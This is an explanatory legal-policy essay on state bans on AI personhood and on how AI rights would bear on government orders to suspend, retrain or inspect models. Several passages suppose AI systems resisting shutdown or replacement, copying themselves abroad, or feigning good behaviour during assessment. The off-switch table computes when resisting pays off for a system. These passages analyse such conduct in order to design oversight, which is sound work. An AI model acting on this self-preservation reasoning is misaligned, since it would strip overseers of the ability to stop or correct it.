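Later sponsors were thinking about AI itself. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions suicides among people attached to AI companions and attempts to run chatbots for public office. Senator Mark Pody, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to distinguish man-made systems from "God-created life". Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, likewise relies on the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and told reporters that being able to speak would not make a donkey human.

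Other lawmakers were mainly worried about blame. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". In Kentucky, a proposal by Democrat Adrielle Camuel would confirm that AI is neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

This concern seems to have broadened the bills' support. In Idaho and Utah combined, Republicans voted 162–5 for the laws and Democrats voted 34–3 against them. Tennessee's bill received a 93–2 vote in one chamber, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, and Oklahoma's received a 94–2 vote. Both results required votes from many Democrats.

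### Embryos and corporations

For an article in *California Law Review Online*, the legal scholar Sital Kalantry asked the sponsors of the Idaho and Utah laws why they had sponsored them. Nichols replied by email that natural rights are rooted in "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms", and that personhood for machines would confuse courts and contracts. Brooks accepted that AI might eventually show human-like features but said that "basic principles suggest they are not people". When Kalantry asked about embryos, Brooks answered that "pre-birth entities are persons".

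*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) concludes that the sponsors use human genetics as their test for personhood. Both states have laws that treat embryos as human beings for some purposes, and some people defend such laws by pointing to what an embryo could become. Kalantry argues that the same reasoning could apply to an AI system that might one day resemble a person. A genetic test avoids that result, but it is inconsistent with both states' recognition of corporations as legal persons, since corporations have no genes. Kalantry considers this inconsistency arbitrary and a threat to public trust in legislatures.

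The sponsors can partly answer that a state recognises human beings because of what they are and corporations because they are useful. Kalantry's preferred theory also has separate tests for natural and artificial persons. But the sponsors must then explain why AI should not receive personhood on the same grounds as corporations. Genetics is irrelevant to that question, but the worry about companies escaping blame is relevant, and it is also Kalantry's main reason for opposing AI personhood.

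### Which claims the laws would stop

A state decides who can own property, make contracts and sue under its own law, but it cannot take away a right that the U.S. Constitution protects. In *Bellotti*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Massachusetts judges who had tried to limit companies' speech based on their own understanding of corporate personhood.

The laws therefore have no effect on most of the claims that companies have brought. xAI's speech claims and Anthropic's due-process claim depend on the rights of a corporation, which all four states still recognise. A user who asserted a right to receive a chatbot's answers would be relying on a human's right. Utah's statute would not prevent a developer or a user from challenging a Utah safety law.

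These laws might even slightly strengthen developers' property claims. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative policy group, supported Idaho's law because it protected the right to own and control technology. A law that prevents AI from becoming a legal person also ensures that it can still be owned, which benefits developers as much as a right-to-compute law does. These laws don't hurt companies that offer AI shopping assistants either, since Perplexity won its appeal partly because its assistant was a tool.

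These laws matter most when someone sues in an AI system's own name. Idaho put its statute among the rules on who can be a party to a lawsuit, so a state judge there could briefly reject a case like Brunell's. Thaler's patent and copyright claims would have the same outcome as before, because they depended on federal statutes.

Whether an AI system is a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment is a question of federal law, which no state statute can settle. But federal courts use state law to decide whether some unusual kinds of party have the capacity to sue, so a federal judge in Idaho could rely on the state's ban on AI personhood to dismiss an AI system's case without interpreting the amendment.

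None of the four enacted laws would stop a company from following an AI's decisions. They may prevent an AI from formally becoming a company's member or manager where company law requires a "person", but a memberless company doesn't need to give the AI either position. Alexander and Caviola note that the laws do not address companies run by non-persons. Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI.

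Ohio's bill comes closer, since it would bar AI from management and from controlling property. A company could still appoint a human director who approves whatever the software recommends. It could also register in another state, because courts generally decide questions about a company's internal management under the law of the state where it was formed.

### Personhood and liability

In Europe, the idea of AI personhood began as a way to compensate victims. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that suggested considering, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" who would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter calling legal personality for robots inappropriate under any legal model. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, later EU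 proposals dropped the idea.

American sponsors of these laws fear that legal personhood would leave victims with less compensation. A robot can pay damages only if someone has given it money. Kalantry points out that developers might give it too little, and that courts seldom make the people behind a company pay its debts. Ehrett doubts that an AI system could be meaningfully punished and asks whether the responsible entity would be the model or the chatbot built on it. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned more broadly that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility.

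Ehrett also expects personhood to increase developers' power. An AI system can't exist without computers, so the company that owns them would become the natural spokesman for its interests and could resist regulation on its behalf. Ehrett also worries that basing personhood on intelligence would lower the standing of people with intellectual disabilities. This is a serious objection to recognising AI for its mental abilities, and so is Hoel and Aguirre's argument that AI has the wrong kind of consciousness for human-like rights. Neither objection has much force against a corporate type of personhood, which doesn't require a mind.

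Alexander and Caviola reply that a ban could remove a useful way of controlling AI. They imagine an agent that pursues its own goals and causes harm when no human or company is clearly at fault. If the agent could own property, a court could fine it or cut off its access to computing power, and the threat might influence its behaviour even if it felt nothing. They admit that nobody knows whether this would work, and they don't recommend personhood for today's language models. They would rather ban particular rights, such as voting or marriage, and leave the rest open.

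The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws or bills expires or requires legislators to look at new evidence. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It suggests a ten-year expiry date, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. This criticism applies best to bills like Ohio's, which would declare AI non-sentient, since the four enacted laws do not mention consciousness. The enacted laws are also less permanent than the article claims, because legislatures can repeal them. However, legislators may have little reason to do so for AI systems, which can't vote.

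States can decide who is liable for harm caused by an AI system without deciding whether the system is a legal person. California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. A New Jersey bill introduced on 5 October 2026 would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that the bill was still in committee in mid-November. Such rules do more for an injured user than a declaration that the chatbot is not a person, as long as there is a provider to sue. They would help less if nobody admits to running the AI agent that caused the harm. Alexander and Caviola want to keep personhood available for that case.

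## What these rights would mean for shutdown, modification and inspection

Suppose a regulator learns that a widely used AI model has been helping people plan attacks on water systems. It orders the developer to suspend the model at once, retrain it to remove the dangerous behaviour, and admit inspectors. Suppose also that a statute authorises all three orders. Without such a statute, the developer would win a court challenge on that ground alone, because an agency has only the powers legislators give it.

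The developer could object as an ordinary corporation. A company run by the AI could also object if it owned a copy of the weights and a court accepted that the company existed. The AI itself could object only if the law recognised it as a person. Natural personhood would give the AI the most protection, but no American court or legislature has granted it to software.

An order to the developer would also leave some copies running. Anthropic can't switch off a copy of Claude that the military runs on its own systems, and anyone who has downloaded published weights can run them without the developer's help. The regulator would need separate orders for those users, who have property and due-process rights of their own.

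### Suspension before a hearing

Due process usually requires a hearing before the government takes property, but the Supreme Court has long made an exception for emergencies. Casebriefs' *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* describes a case from the early 1900s in which Chicago demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage company because officials considered the meat unfit to eat. The company refused and went to court, arguing that the city owed it a hearing first.

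The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city in 1908, holding that the owner had no right to a hearing before the poultry was destroyed, even though it was in cold storage and might have kept until one. The city could destroy the meat even if it had some value for other purposes, since the company was storing it to sell as food. According to LSU Law's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing*, the owner could sue after the destruction, and the officials' one-sided finding did not affect that suit. Immunity rules have since made it harder to win damages from officials, so the right to sue afterward may protect a developer less today.

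In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a city could destroy spoiled poultry without a prior hearing. Read literally, the decision would let a regulator delete model weights the same way. A modern court would probably hesitate, because weights don't spoil while a hearing takes place and the *Mathews* test considers the risk of mistakes. A mistaken deletion could destroy an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars when suspension would have stopped the model just as quickly.

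*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to the suspension order. A federal law required inspectors to stop a coal mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*, a trial court found that stopping a mine for 30 days without notice or a hearing denied due process. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the government may act before a hearing when public health and safety require speed. It relied partly on the statute's objective criteria for issuing an order. Mine operators could also ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

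Legislators could write an AI law on the same pattern, defining the dangers that justify immediate suspension and guaranteeing a quick hearing afterwards. Evidence that a model is currently helping people attack water systems would easily qualify as an emergency. A worrying laboratory test result or a dispute over contract terms would be harder to call one. In Anthropic's case, which arose from such a dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency that excused the government from hearing the company first.

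An AI-run company that owned its copy of the model would have the same claim as the developer and would probably lose for the same reasons. If it only rented access, it might have no claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before the government stopped funding care at their nursing home, because the decision affected them only indirectly.

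If the AI were a natural person, the order would restrict its own liberty. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the law could still allow this. They distinguish liberty from a right to "continuity of existence", which they expect to be the AI equivalent of the right to life. A suspended system continues to exist as long as someone preserves its weights and state (the memory and other data it was using when it stopped). They compare suspension to dreamless sleep. The closest precedents would then be quarantine and the commitment of dangerous patients to hospital, which restrict liberty to protect the public.

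### When a hearing is worth the delay

Holding the hearing first prevents some mistaken suspensions, but it leaves a possibly dangerous model running in the meantime. The delay is worthwhile when the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the harm it risks. In symbols, that is when

*e* × *C* > *q* × *H*

where *e* is the reduction in the chance of a mistaken suspension, *C* is the cost of such a suspension, *q* is the chance of a disaster during the delay, and *H* is the cost of the disaster.

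Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune, or about $185 million a day. If a mistaken order stopped all of that revenue for 30 days until a later hearing overturned it, the company would lose about $5.5 billion. If a ten-day hearing before the order cut the chance of a mistake from 20 percent to 5 percent, it would save about $830 million on average.

If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the regulator should skip the earlier hearing when the chance of disaster during those ten days is above about 1 in 1,200. If a later hearing could correct a mistake within five days instead of 30, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 7,200. A quick later hearing therefore removes much of the reason for an earlier one, which helps explain why the five-day deadline in *Hodel* mattered.

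These figures are only illustrative. Revenue overstates the developer's loss if customers can switch to another of its models, and it leaves out the losses of customers who can't. The chance of disaster is the least certain number and affects the result most. Judges applying *Mathews* weigh similar considerations without calculating them, and they usually give officials some room for error when lives are at risk.

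### Retraining as compelled speech or product repair

The developer would argue that the retraining order forces it to change its message. xAI made this argument in Colorado, where it called every choice in building Grok an expressive act. A court that agreed would probably apply strict scrutiny. The regulator could still win. Preventing attacks on water systems is plainly a compelling interest, but the regulator would also have to show that the order is narrowly tailored. The developer could propose a filter that blocks the dangerous answers and leaves the model unchanged. The regulator would then need evidence that users could get around the filter.

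The regulator would describe the order as a repair, like an order to a carmaker to fix faulty brakes, which raises no question about expression. Character.AI tried to avoid being treated this way in *Garcia* by arguing that it was a service and so not subject to product-liability law. As Schneier notes, Judge Conway did not accept that argument or the speech defence. She treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

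Courts might draw that line as the Ninth Circuit did in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two readers who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be similar to the charts.

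A chatbot that explains how water treatment works resembles the mushroom guide. An AI agent that finds a flaw in a pump controller and writes code to exploit it is much more like a tool. The regulator would therefore do best to identify the function it wants removed and let the developer choose how to remove it. A court following *Corley*, the DVD case, would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to an order of that kind. An order to make the model's output more favorable to the water board would be an attempt to control opinion and would almost certainly fail in court.

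Retraining might also change the model's answers on unrelated subjects, which would strengthen the developer's objection. No court has settled how the First Amendment applies to an order like this.

An AI-run company could make the same speech claim, although Justice Kennedy's description of corporations as associations of citizens would hardly fit a company without members. It could also argue that the retraining order replaced its management. Government rarely chooses who runs a company, but courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from running public companies. A court might see retraining as a similar response to an unfit manager.

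Alexander and Simon compare retraining an AI that was a natural person to compulsory psychiatric treatment, and say that courts should examine it with the greatest care. The comparison has some support in American law. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court let a prison give antipsychotic drugs to a dangerous, mentally ill inmate against his will, after review by a panel that included medical staff. But the Court also required that the treatment be in the inmate's medical interest. A regulator would remove an AI's dangerous behaviour for the public's benefit, and it isn't obvious what would count as the AI's medical interest.

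Enough retraining might also replace the AI with a different one, in which case the treatment would amount to deletion. The developer could avoid destroying the original by retraining a copy and storing the old weights. The AI's lawyer would reply that the retrained copy was a different AI, and that the government had released it while the client remained in storage.

### What inspectors could demand

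The Fourth Amendment limits inspections as well as police searches. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The company's president refused because the inspector had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled five to three for the company, although a statute allowed the inspection.

The warrant the Court required is fairly easy to get. The agency can show a judge that it chose the company under a general plan with neutral criteria, even if it has no evidence that the company has broken the law. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company. An AI regulator could therefore plan to inspect every developer above a certain size, or some chosen at random, and still arrive unannounced.

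In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court voted five to four to strike down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. Owners who refused could go to jail for up to six months, and the Court held that they must first have a chance to get a neutral review of the demand. The review can be brief, and police who suspect that an owner will tamper with the register can guard it in the meantime. By analogy, a regulator could order a developer to preserve its weights and test results while a judge considered an objection.

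The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect inspections without a warrant. In *Patel* it counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. The exception depends partly on how dangerous an industry is, and advanced AI may be more dangerous than junkyards. It also depends on how thoroughly the government regulates the industry, so a licensing system for AI developers would help the regulator claim the exception.

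The Court also said in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), citing the Chicago poultry case, that its warrant rule does not prevent prompt inspections in an emergency. Inspectors could therefore probably enter at once to find out whether the model was still helping the attackers. Staying for months to study how the company builds its models would require a warrant, the developer's consent or another exception. A demand to copy all the weights might also lead to a takings claim if the copy exposed trade secrets.

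An AI-run company would have the same protection against unreasonable searches as a company with human managers, but it might be easier to inspect. Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, so the company could not withhold the AI's logs on the grounds that they showed a crime. A human manager could refuse to give personally incriminating testimony unless the government granted immunity, but an AI manager that wasn't a legal person would have no such privilege.

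If the AI were a natural person, inspecting its weights might be a search of its mind. Alexander and Simon suggest that AI persons might have a fundamental right to privacy, which courts would have to balance against people's need to monitor them. They leave the question for later work. It is among the most important for safety because an inspector may not be able to trust what a dangerous model reports about itself.

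The privilege against self-incrimination could also be an obstacle to inspection. *Schmerber v. California* (1966) let police take a blood sample from an unwilling driver because the privilege protects testimony, and blood is physical evidence. A regulator would treat a model's weights as physical evidence too. But the Court added that a lie detector test, which measures bodily responses to establish guilt, might amount to testimony. A test that reads a model's internal activity while the model answers questions looks similar.

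### The nine results

The entries assume that a statute authorises each order and that the AI-run company is valid and owns its copy of the model. "Precedent" means that courts have decided closely similar cases about companies, although none concerned an advanced AI model.

| Order | Developer | Company run by the AI | AI as a natural person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend at once | Lawful in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. **Precedent** | Same as for the developer. **Precedent** | Probably lawful for a limited time, with regular reviews. **Conjecture** |
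| Retrain | Probably lawful if it targets a dangerous function, but not if it targets opinions. **Conjecture** | Probably the same, with an added objection about replacing management. **Conjecture** | Possibly lawful as compulsory treatment after a hearing. **Conjecture** |
| Admit inspectors | Lawful with a warrant, or without one in an emergency. **Precedent** | Same, with no privilege against self-incrimination. **Precedent** | Possibly subject to claims of mental privacy and self-incrimination. **Conjecture** |

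### When the developer makes the decision

All nine results concern government orders. A developer that suspends, retrains or deletes its own model needs no warrant and owes the model no hearing.

A customer's contract can require the developer to keep a model available, and an AI-run company might own a copy. But only a right held by the AI could protect it from whoever owned and controlled the copy. Many constitutional rights would not help, because the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause restrains states, not private companies. The Thirteenth Amendment, however, forbids slavery and involuntary servitude no matter who imposes them. If courts accepted an AI system as a natural person under that amendment, its developer might no longer be able to own it or force it to work. Laws against assault and homicide might also apply if courts read "person" in them to include AI.

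Such rights would probably interfere more with ordinary business than with emergency orders. A regulator could justify suspending a model by citing a threat to the water supply, but a developer would have no comparable justification for deleting an old model to save storage or retraining one because customers find it long-winded. A narrower statute could let developers stop running retired models but require them to keep the weights, which would add storage costs.

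### The fear of losing the off-switch

Several prominent people argue that AI rights would make dangerous systems harder to stop. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would eventually mean people weren't allowed to shut them down. Alexander and Simon say that Suleyman, Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark share this concern. Tegmark coordinated the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a ban on legal personhood for AI.

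Hoel (2026) states the objection most generally in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*: rights exist to free their holders from control, so AI rights necessarily reduce human control over AI. Hoel adds that AI systems can copy themselves and argue for their own interests, so they could use almost any right to demand more rights. If they could vote, for example, copies would soon outnumber human voters. The paper with Aguirre recommends that natural persons control every AI system.

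This objection is persuasive for a natural person's right to life and liberty, but less so for a limited right to own property or sue. Corporations have accumulated rights for two centuries, which supports Hoel's warning that one right can lead to another. But governments have kept the power to stop and inspect them throughout. By 1908 the cold-storage company was a person under the Fourteenth Amendment, and Chicago could still destroy its poultry without a hearing.

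Even limited protections might slow safety work. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Debatable AI Persons* considers systems whose claim to full rights is uncertain, and finds that partial protections would still hinder shut-off, testing, confinement and involuntary modification. Even a regulator that won every case could lose time to litigation. Emergency powers would help regulators suspend a system, but they would help less with testing, which usually happens before anyone can prove an emergency.

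Hoel also worries that an AI running a company would benefit from all the company's rights. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a single-member company, similar to an LLC, that an AI agent would run entirely. Alexander and Simon think such companies raise no off-switch problem, because the state can dissolve corporations it has created.

Dissolving an AI-run company would not switch off its computers. The model could keep running until somebody cut its access, and LoPucki warned that such companies could re-register elsewhere, so the regulator would still need to suspend the model itself. An AI-run company could also spend money to defeat a bill authorising suspension. Under *Citizens United*, a court might protect that spending as speech, even though the company would have to obey the law if it passed.

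### Suspension under a right to exist

Alexander and Simon discuss hypothetical future systems. They do not think today's language models qualify as natural persons, and they don't recommend building systems that would. They expect any system that qualifies to be able to reason morally and keep promises. A system that nobody could align with human values probably would not qualify, so it would have no right that interfered with switching it off.

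This condition makes their position less safe in practice than in theory, because a regulator might not know whether a system was trustworthy or only behaved well during the assessment. Alexander and Simon also hold that a state cannot undo natural personhood at its discretion. If officials mistakenly recognised a deceptive system as a person, its lawyers would insist that it keep its rights while the government tried to prove the mistake.

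Under the proposed procedure, a trusted AI without legal personhood would watch for agreed signs of danger and temporarily disable any AI person that showed them. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart the system or keep it suspended. Because the system would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance would represent it and could appeal. Officials would have to justify the suspension again at regular intervals.

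American law only partly supports holding a system in this way because of what it might do. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), it ruled that Louisiana could not keep holding a man it considered dangerous once he was no longer mentally ill. So a court would have to treat misalignment as something like an illness, or create a new category for AI. Suspending a system for a few days would be much easier to justify than keeping it off for years.

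A long suspension also brings back the problem the distinction was meant to solve. Alexander and Simon accept that permanent suspension would amount to deletion. They suggest that the government might have to show at each review that no available technique could fix the system without harming its autonomy, and might have to pay for research into a solution. If the evidence were balanced, the government would lose, and a system that might be dangerous would return to operation. They acknowledge that some risk would remain.

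Alexander and Simon have a practical argument for accepting that risk. In the "off-switch game", a model published in 2017, a system decides whether to let a person turn it off. Alexander and Simon argue that a system has less reason to resist if the law guarantees that someone will preserve it and review its case. A small calculation shows that this argument works only if resisting has some further disadvantage for the system.

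Suppose a system values its future operation at 100 and has a 40 percent chance of escaping shutdown if it resists.

| What the law does | Value of complying | Value of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the system either way | 0 | 40 |
| Suspends a system that complies, with an 80 percent chance of return, and deletes one that resists | 80 | 40 |
| Suspends the system either way, with an 80 percent chance of return | 80 | 88 |

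In the last case, a failed escape leaves the system no worse off than complying, so it has no reason not to try. The law could restore the incentive to comply without resorting to deletion. If a failed escape reduced the chance of return to 50 percent, the value of resisting would fall to 70. Alexander and Simon allow punishment after a trial for serious harm. In some places this might include deletion, which they would treat like the death penalty. The numbers are invented, and a real system may not reason this way or believe the government's promise.

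### A system that copies itself

Suspension works only on copies the authorities can find. If the model in the hypothetical had already copied itself to a rented server abroad, stopping the developer's computers or deleting the developer's weights would not stop that copy. To stop it, the regulator would need help from whoever ran the server, and perhaps from a foreign government.

Deletion has the advantage that nobody can later steal or restart the system. Preserved weights could leak years later, or an employee could run them without permission. Encryption and offline storage would reduce this risk but not remove it. A court might therefore approve deletion if the government showed that it could not store a very dangerous system safely. Under Alexander and Simon's approach, the government would have to show that no less restrictive measure was adequate.

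Copying also makes hearings harder to arrange. If each copy were a separate natural person, a system could create thousands of claimants overnight, each entitled to a representative and a place in storage. Quarantine law offers a partial solution. Under it, officials can restrict everyone exposed to a disease without first proving that each person is infected. A statute could similarly let officials suspend every copy that shared the dangerous weights, and provide for one hearing on the common defect. Copies with different memories might still need individual reviews later.

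Alexander and Simon list a persistent identity among the possible criteria for natural personhood but don't settle whether it is necessary. They think it may be easier to establish for a robot whose mind depends on one body and cannot be backed up. A system that copied itself freely might not meet this criterion, in which case the systems that are hardest to suspend would also be the least likely to have a right against deletion.

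### Economic rights as a safety measure

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for AI rights without relying on an AI's consciousness or dignity. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as people that can carry out long plans. They propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries.

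Their argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma. People and AGIs would both do better if neither attacked, but each side has reason to attack no matter what it expects the other to do. Suppose an AGI shares 40 percent of its developer's goals. The developer would want to replace it with a system that shares 80 percent, and the AGI would want to prevent this because it could not pursue its own goals after a shutdown. Each side's precautions make the other less secure. Threatening the AGI with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects the developer to switch it off.

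Salib and Goldstein do not think a right against arbitrary shutdown would solve this problem. People could not credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems became more powerful, and any security it gave the AGI would leave people worse off. Trade can benefit both sides. People might exchange computing power for a cancer treatment, and each completed deal would give both sides a reason to wait for the next. These contracts would be too small to guarantee peace by themselves, since no court could enforce an agreement not to destroy humanity, but the expected profits would give both sides a reason to avoid war.

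Whether an AGI would gain more from trade than from an attack depends on how likely the trade is to continue. In another invented example, an AGI gains 10 a year from trade, and the relationship has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year. The expected total is 200, so an attack worth 120 would be a bad choice. If people often deleted such systems and the chance of survival fell to 80 percent, trade would be worth only 50 and the attack would be worth more.

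People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AGIs become better at every task. An AGI's time could be so valuable elsewhere that it would pay people to do work it could do better itself. This standard argument from comparative advantage is sound, but it does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, or that a powerful AGI would prefer buying resources to seizing them.

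Salib and Goldstein say that economic rights are "not a panacea" and that conflict could still arise in many ways. Hoel would object that property gives an AI the means to pursue more power. But an AI with property also has something a court can take away, so Salib and Goldstein regard these rights as necessary for imposing enforceable duties on AGIs.

Economic rights would complicate the regulator's orders but would not normally prevent an emergency suspension or an inspection with a warrant. An AI that owned property could ask for compensation if the government seized that property, and an AI with a valuable contract might be entitled to a hearing. The developer would be a greater threat to these rights than the regulator, because it could make an AI's contracts worthless by deleting the AI before anyone paid. The law might therefore need to require developers to preserve an AI's weights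 until it has settled its contracts, unless a regulator proves that deletion is necessary.
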